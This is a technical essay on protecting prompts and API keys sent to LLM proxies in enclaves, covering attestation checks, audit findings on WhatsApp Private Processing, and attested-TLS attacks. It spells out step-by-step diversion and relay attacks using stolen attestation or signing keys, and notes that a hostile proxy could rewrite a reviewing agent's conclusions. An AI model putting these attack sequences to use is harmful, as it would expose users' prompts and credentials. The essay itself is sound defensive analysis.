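Code in an enclave protects a prompt only if the client checks that code before sending anything. The client decides once per release which measurement to accept. At the start of every session, the client's software then confirms that the machine it has reached is running that release.

Much of the evidence on how these checks fail comes from WhatsApp. Its Private Processing system summarises messages with language models in AMD SEV-SNP confidential virtual machines, and the phone app has to verify a machine before sending it anything. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a pre-launch review by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists 28 issues. Eight were high-severity, and five of those were missing checks. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fully or partly fixed all eight before launch.

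### Once per release

The client, or somebody the client trusts, first reads the proxy's source code. If nobody does, a dishonest operator can publish a malicious proxy, and the later checks will confirm that it is running.

The client then builds the program from that source and compares its measurement with the one the operator published. Without this comparison, the operator could publish clean source and run something else. The comparison needs a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same bytes. Ordinary builds vary with timestamps, file order and current library versions, so two builds of the same source seldom match.

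The AEGIS image builds reproducibly, but WhatsApp's did not. Engineers compiled its bootloader by hand and kept it in an internal store. Trail of Bits describes how one of them could have swapped in a version that checked only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash when loading Linux. Finding a malicious file that matches those 4 bytes takes about $2^{32}$ (4 billion) attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer, and the altered bootloader would have behaved normally in every test. Meta has since automated its builds, but outsiders still can't fully reproduce them.

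*Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to an enclave toolkit called dstack, describes reproducible builds as often impractical for complex applications. Its alternative is to compile the program inside an enclave, so that an attestation can link the finished image to its source. The client then does not have to rebuild the program, but the build enclave becomes part of the trusted computing base.

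Next, the client looks for the release in a transparency log, a public record that anyone can add entries to but nobody should be able to remove them from. Without a log, the operator could show one targeted client a flawed build that nobody else sees, leaving only that client to catch the flaw.

AEGIS uses a log built as a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all its entries, pair by pair, into one root hash. To show that the log contains a release, the operator supplies the hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry, about $\log_2 n$ of them for $n$ entries, or 30 for a billion. A second proof shows that the current tree extends the one the client last saw, so nobody has since dropped or rewritten an entry. Xie and colleagues tested this on a live public log. The client accepted a genuine release and rejected a release that was missing from the log, one that differed from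 its entry, and a log that had forked or been rolled back. A dishonest log operator could still show different trees to different clients, and only outside observers who compare the trees can detect this.

WhatsApp's log is weaker because users have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it. Cloudflare keeps the log as a simple list rather than a Merkle tree, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025). Trail of Bits found that the app also accepted entries from test logs that nobody monitored, where an engineer could have registered a malicious image unnoticed.

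Finally, the client pins the measurement, which means storing it and accepting no other. If the client instead asked the operator at each connection which measurement to expect, it would accept whatever code the operator was running.

### Once per session

In AEGIS, the sidecar on the developer's machine does the remaining checks automatically and stops at the first failure:

1. It sends the enclave a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and requires the attestation to contain it. Without a nonce, an attacker can replay an old attestation. WhatsApp's attestations originally had none. As Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains, somebody who broke into one machine once, and stole its attestation and connection keys, could have impersonated it indefinitely from anywhere in the world. Nitro's attestations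 carry a nonce only if the application asks for one. Their signing certificates last three hours, according to AWS, so without a nonce an attacker could reuse an attestation for about that long.
2. It verifies the signature and the chain of certificates up to the vendor's root key. Otherwise an attacker can simply write an attestation with the right measurement and needs no enclave at all. (An attacker with a stolen attestation key still passes.) On AMD machines the client should also take the firmware's patch level from AMD's certificate. WhatsApp's app took it from the attestation, where compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version.
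3. It rejects debug mode, which lets a developer look inside a running enclave. On Intel TDX, debug mode opens the enclave's memory to the host. Nitro fills the measurements of a debug enclave with zeros, as AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* warns, so all debug programs look alike. A client whose expected value was accidentally left at zero would accept any of them.
4. It compares the measurement with the pinned one. If it didn't, the attacker could run any program in a genuine enclave and pass.
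5. It confirms that the attestation contains a hash of the certificate on its own connection. This blocks a relay attack, in which the attacker forwards a genuine enclave's attestation but controls the connection.
6. Only now does it send the prompt and the gateway credential.

The sidecar then accepts only that certificate for the rest of the session. In a test by Xie and colleagues, changing the certificate broke the connection before the new endpoint received a request. AEGIS does not repeat the attestation during a session. Repeating it could reveal a withdrawn release or firmware version, but not that an attacker had taken over the program after it started, because the platform measures the program when it loads. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and industry partners published a draft framework for continuous attestation in August 2026.

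A failed check also has to stop the program. WhatsApp's virtual machines verified some of their files against the log at startup. When Trail of Bits altered one, the verification step printed an error, but the main service started anyway. Ordinary tests miss this fault because they use correct files, so the builder has to test with altered files and confirm that nothing runs.

### Why a receipt comes too late

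Some attested proxies let the client send the prompt first and check a signed receipt afterwards. A failed check then reveals a leak too late to prevent it. Users can also make mistakes when checking. On OpenGradient's *Verify Attestation* page, for example, a user pastes in the fields of a response to check its signature, and the step labelled "Bind to content" is optional. Xie and colleagues argue that keeping the prompt on the client's machine until the check passes removes such mistakes, since the client has only one way to succeed.

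Coding agents have a further problem with receipts, because they may run a streamed tool call before the rest of the response arrives. Suppose the model outputs a call to run `npm install lodash` after two seconds, then spends ten more explaining the change. The proxy can't issue a receipt with a hash of the whole response until the response ends, so if it changed the package name, the agent will have been running the attacker's package for ten seconds before the check fails. An agent could hold every tool call until the receipt arrived, but it would lose much of the benefit of streaming. An attested session avoids this problem because TLS authenticates each piece on arrival, and the client has already verified that only the program it reviewed can alter the response.

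Receipts are still useful for proving to someone else, months later, what a proxy did. Newer designs combine them with a check before sending. In OpenGradient's current documentation, the client takes the gateway's key from a public registry of approved measurements, encrypts the request to that key before sending it, and checks the signature on the reply. The client therefore relies on whoever approves entries in the registry. Phala also has clients verify its gateway before sending, and supplies receipts afterwards.

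### What reading the code can establish

Xie and colleagues prove that the release and session checks together tie the running program to its source. The probability that a prompt reaches an enclave running anything except the image built from the audited source has this upper bound:

$$\mathsf{Adv}^{\text{anchoring}} \le \mathsf{Adv}^{\text{attestation}} + \mathsf{Adv}^{\text{collision}} + \mathsf{Adv}^{\text{signature}}$$

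The terms measure how well an attacker can forge an attestation, find two different builds with the same measurement, and forge the operator's signature on a release. They don't measure whether the source code leaks its input. No general procedure can decide that for an arbitrary program, so somebody has to read the code or prove a narrower property of it.

AEGIS's trusted relay has 851 lines in five files, which a person could read in a day. To test whether a coding agent could review it instead, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of the relay's security rules. Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, and OpenAI's Codex found eight. Codex missed a mismatch between a destination's host and path, and a case where the host could control which model the request named. Neither agent reported a violation in the clean version.

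Ten flaws are too few to establish a detection rate. An agent that caught only 74% of such flaws would still find all ten about once in twenty tries, and a 95% confidence interval for Codex's result runs from 44% to 97%. The test is also too small to show which of the two agents is better, and with only one clean version, it provides little evidence about false alarms. Xie and colleagues planted the flaws by breaking rules they had written themselves, whereas a dishonest operator would disguise a backdoor and might add comments to mislead an agent reading the code. They present the test as evidence that commodity agents can usefully review a small relay, not that such a review is complete, which seems right.

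(A client who tries this should connect the agent directly to its provider. If the agent works through the proxy under review, a hostile proxy can rewrite its conclusions.)

A proxy that inspects traffic would take much longer to review. NCC Group (2025), a second firm that examined WhatsApp's system, spent 115 person-days on it. That system is far larger than AEGIS, but its review is a better guide to how much work it would take to review a large enclave like Portcullis's. The AEGIS pilot left out the enclave toolkit, base image and compiler, which Xie and colleagues expect the wider community to audit once for everyone.

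### Rules that change every week

A relay's measurement can go months without changing, except for security fixes and new provider addresses. An inspection proxy needs new detection rules whenever a company starts issuing a new kind of API key or somebody finds a new way to hide malicious instructions.

If the rules are part of the enclave image, each rule update changes the measurement, and every client has to repeat the release checks before its requests work again. NanoGPT, which sells access to models hosted in enclaves, withholds a route until its new measurements have been independently verified. This is safe, but a filter updated daily would often be unavailable. If the rules are outside the image, the measurement stays the same, but the host can supply an empty rule file, so that the filter finds nothing even though the attestation still verifies.

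The host may be able to do more harm than emptying the file, because loading data can sometimes run code. WhatsApp's virtual machines read some settings after the platform had computed the measurement, and one of those settings could make them load a library chosen by an attacker. They also stored models in Python's pickle format, and a pickle file can run arbitrary code when a program loads it. Meta fixed both faults. An operator who installs a new detection model in pickle format may unknowingly install code that no client has reviewed.

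Meta's own solution keeps changeable files outside the image but makes the measured code check them. As Meta describes it, each kind of file has its own section of the transparency log, including prompts, models and the thresholds for integrity checks. The host delivers each file with proof that the log contains it. Code inside the virtual machine checks this proof before loading the file and includes the proof in the attestation, so the client can check it too. An inspection proxy could handle its rules the same way. As with Wang and Tian's signed contracts, the rules could change without changing the measurement, and any special rules the operator made for one client would also leave a public trace in the log.

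The host could still supply an old rule file that had once been valid, so entries have to expire. Meta's entries expire after weeks for the base system, which gets a new release every week, and after months for models. A list of withdrawn files comes out every three hours, and each copy is valid for 24 hours, so a host that held back newer lists could keep a withdrawn file in use for up to a day. Expiry also requires a clock that the host can't turn back. Meta uses a tamper-resistant counter in AMD's processor, set from an authenticated time server. The client also sends its own timestamp, and the machine uses whichever time is later. AEGIS stores nothing between requests, so if it used rules, it would have no record of the newest ones it had seen, and the client would need to state the oldest version it accepts.

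WhatsApp's hash for a set of private files covered their contents but not their names, so a host could rename the files in an approved set and have one loaded in place of another. Meta left this unfixed, on the grounds that the files contain no code. The same flaw could be serious in a filter. If the filter kept blocked and allowed domains in separate files, a host might be able to allow every blocked domain by swapping the files' names.

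A simpler option is to trust a signature instead of a particular image. Nitro's PCR8 measurement covers the certificate that signed the image, so it stays the same across releases. A client that pins only PCR8 accepts anything the certificate's owner signs. This suits a company that runs its own proxy, is concerned only about the host, and keeps the signing key elsewhere. It doesn't protect against a dishonest operator, who has the key, or an attacker who takes over a release system that holds the key.

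Meta publishes only the hashes of its models and prompts, and shows the contents to reviewers under confidentiality agreements. A proxy operator with secret rules could do the same. Clients would know that they were getting the reviewed rules, but would have to trust the reviewers' judgment that the rules were good.

### Tools that do the checking

Teep (2026) is an open-source program that runs on the developer's machine, in the same position as the AEGIS sidecar. Before forwarding a request, it runs up to 29 checks on the server, covering things like the nonce, the debug setting, the measurements and whether the software appears in a public log. It runs 13 more if the server is behind an attested gateway. The first request takes an extra 200–500 ms. Teep then reuses the result for ten minutes, adding less than 1 ms to each request.

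Teep blocks a request only if a check it enforces fails. Its documentation describes other failures as known limitations, so a user who wants to know what "verified" means has to read the full list for each provider. Teep is made for services that run open models in enclaves, so a proxy to OpenAI or Anthropic would need its own version.

Some clients rely on a third party for verification. Cohere, which develops language models, lets a client either examine the hardware evidence itself or accept a signed token from Intel's attestation service, which has examined it. The token makes the client simpler, but adds an online service to the trusted computing base. The service also refreshes the token only periodically, so it may not reflect the machine's current state.

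### TRACE

Most of these systems record what ran in their own format, and TRACE is an attempt at a common one. The chip makers AMD and Intel developed it with Microsoft, the enclave software company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They introduced it in June 2026, and the Linux Foundation (2026) took it over in August.

A TRACE record is a single signed file about one run of an AI agent. It contains the enclave's measurement, a hash of the policy in force, a hash of the agent's tool calls, details of how the software was built, a verifier's verdict, and a link to a public log. The policy hash is probably the most useful field for an inspection proxy, because it would show which version of the rules applied to a given request.

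TRACE does not replace the checks before sending, because its record arrives after the prompt has been sent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) compares it to a tamper-resistant receipt. Mboizi (2026) points out in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that a record does not prove that the agent's decisions were correct or safe.

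The values in a record are also only as reliable as the enclave's source for them. The project's sample record, for an agent that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, includes a hash of the model's weights. An agent or proxy that reaches Claude through Anthropic's API has no access to the weights, so it could only copy such a hash from somewhere else.

The specification is still a draft, and its developers warn of breaking changes before version 1.0. Its library was downloaded nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, although automated builds inflate such figures. The first version supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100 graphics processor, but does not list Nitro Enclaves, which both AEGIS and OpenGradient's gateway run on.

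## Making sure the connection ends at the right machine

A valid attestation protects a prompt only if the attested enclave also holds the keys to the client's connection. Protocols that try to guarantee this are called attested TLS. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that several of these protocols, including some in commercial products, do not guarantee it.

### Tying an attestation to a handshake

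TLS opens with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. In TLS 1.3, the current version, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The client picks a random secret $x$ and sends $X = g^x$, its public key share.
2. The server picks its own secret $y$ and sends $Y = g^y$. Both sides can now compute $g^{xy}$, from which they derive the traffic keys. An eavesdropper who sees only $X$ and $Y$ can't.
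3. The server sends its certificate and signs the handshake so far with the certificate's private key.
4. Both sides send a short "Finished" message to confirm that they have the same keys, and the client starts sending data.

The server therefore uses two private keys. The signing key behind its certificate proves its identity and is reused across many connections. The secret $y$ is new for each connection and lets whoever holds it read that connection's traffic. Someone who steals the signing key can't read connections made by the real server, but can impersonate it to a new client using their own $y$.

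An enclave can include a few bytes of its choice in an attestation, and designs for attested TLS differ in what those bytes are and when the enclave supplies them. In Intel's RA-TLS, the enclave creates a signing key pair before the handshake, obtains an attestation that contains the public key's hash, and puts the public key and the attestation into a self-signed certificate. This works within ordinary TLS, but the attestation may be old, and no outside authority has confirmed the server's name.

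Other designs produce the attestation during the handshake and include a fresh nonce from the client. But the enclave has to send the attestation before the keys for application data exist, so the attestation can't contain anything derived from those keys. The client learns that a genuine enclave responded to its nonce, but can't tell whether that enclave holds the keys to the traffic that follows.

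The remaining option is to attest after the handshake. Both sides derive an extra value, which TLS calls exported keying material, from the secrets of their connection, and the enclave puts that value in the attestation. The client has to hold back its prompt until it has verified the attestation and confirmed that the value matches its own. This check still doesn't establish who owns the machine.

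### A diversion attack

Suppose a coding agent connects to an inspection proxy in an enclave, and an attacker wants the agent's prompts. In a diversion attack, the attacker can get them without touching the real proxy. The attacker needs control of part of the network path and the attestation key of one machine that the agent would accept. That machine can be anywhere in the world, as long as it is the right type and the vendor hasn't revoked its key.

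1. The client sends $X$ and a nonce towards the proxy.
2. The attacker redirects the connection to their own computer, which responds with its own $Y$ and its own signing key.
3. The attacker writes an attestation containing the proxy's published measurement, the client's nonce and a hash of the attacker's signing key, and signs it with the stolen attestation key.
4. The client checks the vendor's certificate chain, the measurement, the nonce and the key hash, and all of them pass.
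5. The client sends the prompt and the attacker reads it. The attacker can then forward the request to the real proxy, so that the client gets a normal reply.

A milder version of the attack needs no stolen key. The attacker starts the same software in a genuine enclave of their own and redirects the client there. They can't read that enclave's memory, but the client is now connected to the wrong party. Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, gave the example of a client trying to reach a bank's website in a February 2025 message to the TLS working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet protocols. The client verifies only that it has reached a computer running the expected software.

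### A relay attack

In a relay attack, the attestation comes from the real proxy. The attacker again needs a place on the network path, but holds a copy of the enclave's TLS signing key instead of an attestation key.

1. The client sends $X$ and a nonce, which the attacker intercepts.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the real enclave and passes on the nonce.
3. The enclave returns a genuine attestation with the nonce and the hash of its public signing key.
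4. The attacker picks a secret $y_A$, sends the client $Y_A = g^{y_A}$ with the enclave's certificate and attestation, and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
5. The client finds a fresh attestation, the right measurement and a signature that matches the attested key, so it accepts.
6. The client encrypts its prompt with keys derived from $g^{x y_A}$, which the attacker can compute. The attacker reads or changes the prompt, sends it to the enclave over the other connection, and does the same with the reply.

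If the attestation contains a nonce but no key, and the client doesn't check the server's identity in any other way, the attacker can do all this with their own signing key.

A brief leak of an enclave's signing key, only a few dozen bytes, gives an attacker every later conversation that they can intercept, for as long as the enclave keeps that key. An attacker who can read the key can presumably read prompts in the enclave too, but they would need continued access to get as much that way. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* lists physical access, side channels and transient execution attacks (which exploit work that a processor does speculatively and then discards) as ways to obtain the key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, add bad random numbers to the list. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while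 reporting success, and software that relied on them might generate a key that an attacker could guess.

### What the formal analyses tested

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found the diversion attacks using ProVerif, which Xie and colleagues also used on AEGIS. They modelled RA-TLS and a draft IETF standard for attestation during the handshake. They assumed that the processor and the guest virtual machine can be trusted, but not the cloud company. They also treated the client and the service that verifies attestations as one party, so the real protocols may be vulnerable to further attacks that can't be found with this model.

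Both protocols send the attestation where TLS normally carries a certificate from a web authority, so nothing establishes the server's name. According to Sardar, this breaks server authentication even if attestation works perfectly. The proposed remedy is to require both the certificate and the attestation, so that an attacker has to break the particular machine that holds the named server's key rather than any machine. This is difficult because the handshake signature proves possession of only one key, and someone has to get the web certificate's private key into the enclave without exposing it to the host.

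The later work on relay attacks started from a version of the handshake protocol with diversion already fixed. It tested whether the client and the attested enclave really share three things: the secret $g^{xy}$, the keys that protect the handshake, and the keys that protect application data. The attacker in this model can learn the enclave's signing key. Sardar and colleagues list the seven bindings tested:

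- the client's TLS nonce
- a separate attestation nonce
- the early exporter, a value that TLS derives at the start of the handshake
- the server's public key
- the attestation nonce with the early exporter
- the attestation nonce with the public key
- the attestation nonce, the early exporter and the public key together

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. The model covers only connections in which the server alone authenticates itself, and it leaves out handshakes that resume an earlier session. The researchers published their ProVerif files, and some IETF participants reproduced the results independently.

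### Cocos, WhatsApp and Contrast

CVE-2026-33697 is the public record for the relay flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI workloads. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* also lists Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, as vulnerable. The proof of concept was archived in July 2026. In September, Privasys, another vendor, switched to performing attestation after the handshake.

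Sardar points out that the Trail of Bits review of WhatsApp's system did not find the relay attack. Meta's binding has since changed. The August 2026 version of *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* lists it as the client's TLS nonce, and the September version lists it as an attestation nonce with the server's public key. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered both Meta's system and Contrast vulnerable.

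They also compare the 7.5 score with lower scores for hardware flaws, such as 5.3 for an AMD memory flaw called BadRAM, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. The scores don't really support this, because a relay attack on a key-bound attestation needs a leaked key, and attacks on the hardware are one of the main ways to leak one. Two prominent physical attacks in their comparison, TEE.fail and Wiretap.fail, have no score.

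A more ordinary bug in Cocos had a severity score of 9.1. On AMD machines, Cocos could accept an attestation whose binding field was empty or missing. Builders should test directly that their systems reject such attestations.

Contrast, which runs containers in confidential virtual machines, has a separate record, CVE-2026-100835, with a score of 7.4. According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), versions before 1.16.0 accepted any valid attestation with the expected measurements and firmware level, regardless of which machine produced it. An attacker who could intercept the traffic and extract secrets from a single enclave machine of their own could therefore impersonate any Contrast service. Despite the title, this is closer to a diversion attack in the terms of Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*,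 because the attacker exploits a compromised machine elsewhere and doesn't need a key from the real service. (RATS is the IETF's group on remote attestation.)

### The reply from practitioners

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) argues that the failure was in the binding, not the hardware root of trust. The enclaves still isolate their memory and sign truthful attestations, but the protocols don't tie those attestations to the right connection. Some press coverage treated these findings as a problem with enclaves in general. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) is a fairly mild example.

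This is correct about the vendors' root keys, which none of the attacks breaks. It is too reassuring about individual machines, because the serious diversion attack starts with an attestation key extracted from a machine, and the strongest relay attack starts with a key leaked from an enclave.

Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative. In Anjuna's design, a client or key service first attests the enclave, gives it a secret only if it passes, and then uses that secret to authenticate the connection. A machine without valid evidence therefore can't impersonate the proxy. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can produce valid evidence and could collect the secret, so diversion remains possible, contrary to Van Lare's conclusion. The channel that delivers the secret must also be securely bound to the enclave.

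### AEGIS against both attacks

A certificate contains the server's public key, so the nonce and certificate hash in an AEGIS attestation are almost the same as the combination of attestation nonce and public key that failed in the relay analysis. Sardar and colleagues did not test AEGIS, and their proofs concern attestation during the handshake, but we can trace each attack through the checks that Xie and colleagues describe.

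The certificate hash stops a relay attacker who doesn't have the enclave's signing key, but not one who has stolen it. An attacker with the key can present the enclave's real certificate, forward the sidecar's nonce, and return a genuine attestation in which everything matches. Pinning the certificate for the rest of the session doesn't help, because the attacker is using the same one. The stolen key works until the enclave changes its certificate. Xie and colleagues found no such attack in their ProVerif analysis because they assumed that the enclave keeps its keys secret, while in the relay model the signing key can leak.

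An attacker with a stolen attestation key could also divert the connection and pass every check, but this is difficult on Nitro, where AEGIS runs. Amazon signs the attestations and keeps the machines in its own data centres, so an attacker can't buy one and take it apart. If somebody moved AEGIS to Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP without adding a check of which machine is answering, a key extracted from any accepted server would be enough to divert the connection.

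The milder diversion, to a genuine enclave owned by someone else, seems to work on Nitro too. The checks cover the measurement but not the server's name or owner, and anyone with an Amazon account could run a published AEGIS image. The relay would still hide the prompt from its host, but it gives that host the gateway credential. The attacker, who now owns the host, could then use the credential at the real proxy. The attacker would also supply the provider key, so the request would run on their account.

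A web certificate for the proxy's name would stop an outsider from doing this, but not the proxy's operator, who controls the name. The operator would gain nothing by stealing the gateway credential, though, because it issued that credential. Nitro's attestations can also include a measurement of the parent server's ID, which a client could pin if the proxy always runs on the same few servers.

### Binding to the connection itself

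Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe what an attacker needs in a way that makes the available repairs easier to see. Let $T$ mean that the attacker can pass the client's check on the server's identity. Let $R$ mean that they have a live enclave that the client would accept and can recover the prompt through it. Let $B$ mean that they have a copy of the private key that the attestation vouches for. Either of these combinations is enough to read the prompt:

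$$T \wedge R \qquad \text{or} \qquad T \wedge B$$

In many designs, the signing key that identifies the server is also the key in the attestation, so stealing it supplies both $T$ and $B$. AEGIS does not separately check the server's name, so $B$ alone is sufficient.

Their system, TLSLatch, attests the server's key share $Y$ instead of its signing key. A program inside the confidential virtual machine watches the handshake messages that leave it, confirms that $Y$ belongs to one of the machine's own active connections, and requests an attestation containing

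$$b = H(\text{server role},\ \text{group},\ Y)$$

where $H$ is a hash function and the group is the mathematical setting in which the two sides compute $g^{xy}$. On the client's computer, a second program lets the opening message through and holds everything after it, including the client's "Finished". It computes $b$ from the $Y$ that the client actually received, and releases the held packets only if the attestation matches.

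An attacker with the server's signing key now has two options. They can send the client their own $Y_A$, but the program in the enclave will not attest it because the enclave never sent it over any of its connections. Or they can forward the enclave's real $Y$. The attestation then matches, but they can't decrypt the traffic because they don't know $y$. Gu and colleagues prove that such an attacker recovers a random secret of $\ell$ bits with probability at most $2^{-\ell}$, the chance of guessing it, plus a negligible term.

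The proof assumes that the operating system and the watching program inside the enclave are honest, and that clients disable TLS session resumption and early data. It also doesn't cover forged attestations. Sardar and colleagues argue that a binding needs a secret shared by both sides, whereas $Y$ is public. TLSLatch depends instead on the enclave's software to attest only key shares whose secrets stay inside, which makes that software part of the trusted computing base.

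The check adds little delay for a proxy. Gu and colleagues ran the server on a processor from the Chinese maker Hygon and measured an extra 2.89–5.84 ms for a 1 KB request on a new connection, depending on the client's operating system. For a 64 MB transfer, the total time rose by only 0.4–4.6%, because the client's program no longer handles the traffic once the check has passed. Producing the attestation took about 3.4 ms and also limited capacity. At 64 simultaneous requests, each on a new connection, the server completed 271 a second. A batch mode that attests many connections together reached 2,894 a second, or 94% of plain TLS, but it confirmed the oldest connection in each batch an average of more than four seconds late, which is too late to protect a prompt.

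Attestation after the handshake blocks the relay more directly. The attacker has separate connections to the client and the enclave, with different secrets. The enclave attests the value exported from its connection with the attacker, which doesn't match the client's value even if the attacker holds the signing key. An attacker with a stolen *attestation* key can still sign the value the client expects, so the client must also check the server's name against its web certificate.

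In the RATS guidelines, Sardar reports no known attacks on this method, though a formal proof is still in progress. Some caution is reasonable, because Sardar thought in the 2025 message that a similar early draft looked vulnerable to diversion and relay attacks.

AEGIS could probably adopt this method with little new code, since it controls the software at both ends. The sidecar would compare the exported value as well as the nonce and certificate hash. AEGIS would need a new attestation for every connection instead of one per session, but this would add little overhead for an agent that keeps its connections open.

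The IETF has set up a working group called SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) to standardise attested TLS. According to Sardar (2026), who argued for its creation, it is the first IETF working group to have formal analysis in its charter. Whether attestation should happen during or after the TLS handshake is still in dispute. The draft that failed the earlier analysis was withdrawn in July 2026, but a successor keeps attestation during the handshake and adds a later step for repeating it. Sardar and colleagues object that the new binding still lacks a shared secret, and that if the later step stops the attack, the earlier one only adds complexity. A separate draft, IETF's *Intra-vs-post* (2026), collects the group's opinions in the hope of reaching a consensus. A builder who needs attested TLS now will have to choose a design before there is a standard.

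### Proving who owns the machine

None of these bindings lets the client tell whether a server is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's workbench. If an attacker has extracted a machine's attestation key, the client needs some other reason to reject that machine.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) uses the unique identifier that Intel, AMD and Arm give each processor with enclave support. The organisation that runs the machines reads each identifier from evidence signed by the chip maker and issues a certificate for it. After the usual attestation checks, the client confirms that the identifier in the evidence matches one of these certificates. A stolen attestation key doesn't help the attacker, because the chip maker's own certificates tie that key to the processor it came from.

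The extra check took 5.2 ms on Intel TDX, adding 36% to the time for verifying an attestation. On SGX it took 5.5 ms but added only 4.5%, because a remote Microsoft service did the ordinary verification, which took longer. An organisation can also withdraw a certificate when it sells a machine or discovers a break-in, without waiting for the chip maker.

Several other schemes answer the same question:

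| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Arm's CCA | Clients must obtain and trust each organisation's certificates |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX, TDX | Tied to Intel's identifiers and software |
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for cloud companies registered with it | SEV-SNP | Not meant for other organisations |
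| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a TPM | Machines with a TPM | 300–550 ms for the TPM's signature |
| Proof of Cloud | Members of an alliance, by majority vote | Machines that members have registered | Costly registration, such as visits to the machine |

Intel's scheme has the same structure as TEE Anchor, so its overhead is probably similar. VLEK replaces the key that signs the attestation, so the client has no extra signature to check. A TPM is a separate security chip, or software that emulates one. It is slower, and flaws in the TPM could undermine the proof.

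Sakurai assumes that an enclave's signing key can leak only through physical access, and argues from this that TEE Anchor also protects against relay attacks. The case of AMD's faulty random numbers suggests that the assumption is too strong. If a key leaks through a software fault, the attacker can relay an attestation from the correct machine and pass the ownership check. A proxy exposed to both attacks therefore needs a binding to the connection as well as a proof of ownership.

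The proof is also only as trustworthy as the organisation that certifies the machine. An operator who keeps the proxy in their own building can certify the machine and then attack it, so a client who distrusts the operator needs somebody else, such as a cloud company, to certify it. Clients also need a reliable way to learn which machines are legitimate, a problem that Sakurai leaves open. A company that owns three proxy servers could pin three identifiers, but a proxy in a rented virtual machine may start on any of thousands of servers, and only the cloud company can identify them.

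## Keeping API keys away from the host

An LLM proxy handles three kinds of secret, and an enclave that hides one of them may leave the others with the host.

| Secret | What a thief can do with it | Does an ordinary proxy's host see it? | Does AEGIS's host see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider key | Call the model provider from anywhere, at the proxy owner's expense | Yes | Yes, the host stores it |
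| Gateway credential | Use the proxy in a client's name | Yes | Yes, the enclave passes it on |
| Secrets inside the prompt | Use whatever the secret opens, such as a database | Yes | No |

AEGIS protects prompts but not API keys. Xie and colleagues accept this because their adversary is the proxy's operator, who owns the provider accounts and issued the gateway credentials. An outsider who breaks into the host has much more to gain from the keys. The attackers in both LiteLLM compromises were looking for provider keys, which they would have found on an AEGIS host.

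The gateway credential is the easier of the two to hide. If it is long and random, the enclave could send the host only a hash of it, which the host could look up in its list of clients. An intruder on the host would then find nothing that the proxy accepts as a credential.

The provider key is harder to protect because the enclave has to get it from somewhere. Building it into the enclave image doesn't work, since the host loads the image and can read it. In OpenGradient's design, a script on the host sends the gateway its keys once, after the gateway starts. An intruder with root can restart the enclave and read the keys when the script sends them again. NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which keeps the provider key out of a coding agent's sandbox by adding it to each request on the host. This helps prevent the agent from leaking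 the key but doesn't protect it from a compromised host.

### Releasing a key only to attested code

In attestation-gated key release, a key service releases a secret only to an enclave with an approved measurement. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the same method for model weights, where the model's owner checks an enclave before releasing the decryption key.

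Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS) supports this for Nitro Enclaves. KMS holds master keys that never leave it, and uses them to encrypt and decrypt small pieces of data on request. Following AWS's instructions, the proxy's operator first prepares the provider key on a trusted machine, away from the host:

1. The operator creates a master key in KMS and requests a data key, which arrives in two copies, one in plaintext and one encrypted under the master key.
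2. They encrypt the provider key with the plaintext copy, delete that copy, and store the two ciphertexts where the host can fetch them.
3. They write a key policy that lets KMS decrypt with this master key only if the request contains an attestation with the proxy's measurement.

The rest happens each time the enclave starts:

4. The enclave creates a key pair and obtains an attestation that contains the public key.
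5. It sends KMS the attestation and the encrypted data key. The request travels through the host and also needs ordinary AWS credentials.
6. KMS verifies the attestation's signature, rejects it if it is more than five minutes old, and compares its measurement with the policy.
7. KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again under the enclave's public key. The field that would normally hold the plaintext stays empty, according to AWS.
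8. CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, records the request.
9. The enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the provider key and keeps it only in memory.

The host carries every message but never has access to the provider key. An ordinary secrets manager would give the key to any program with the server's AWS credentials, including one run by an intruder.

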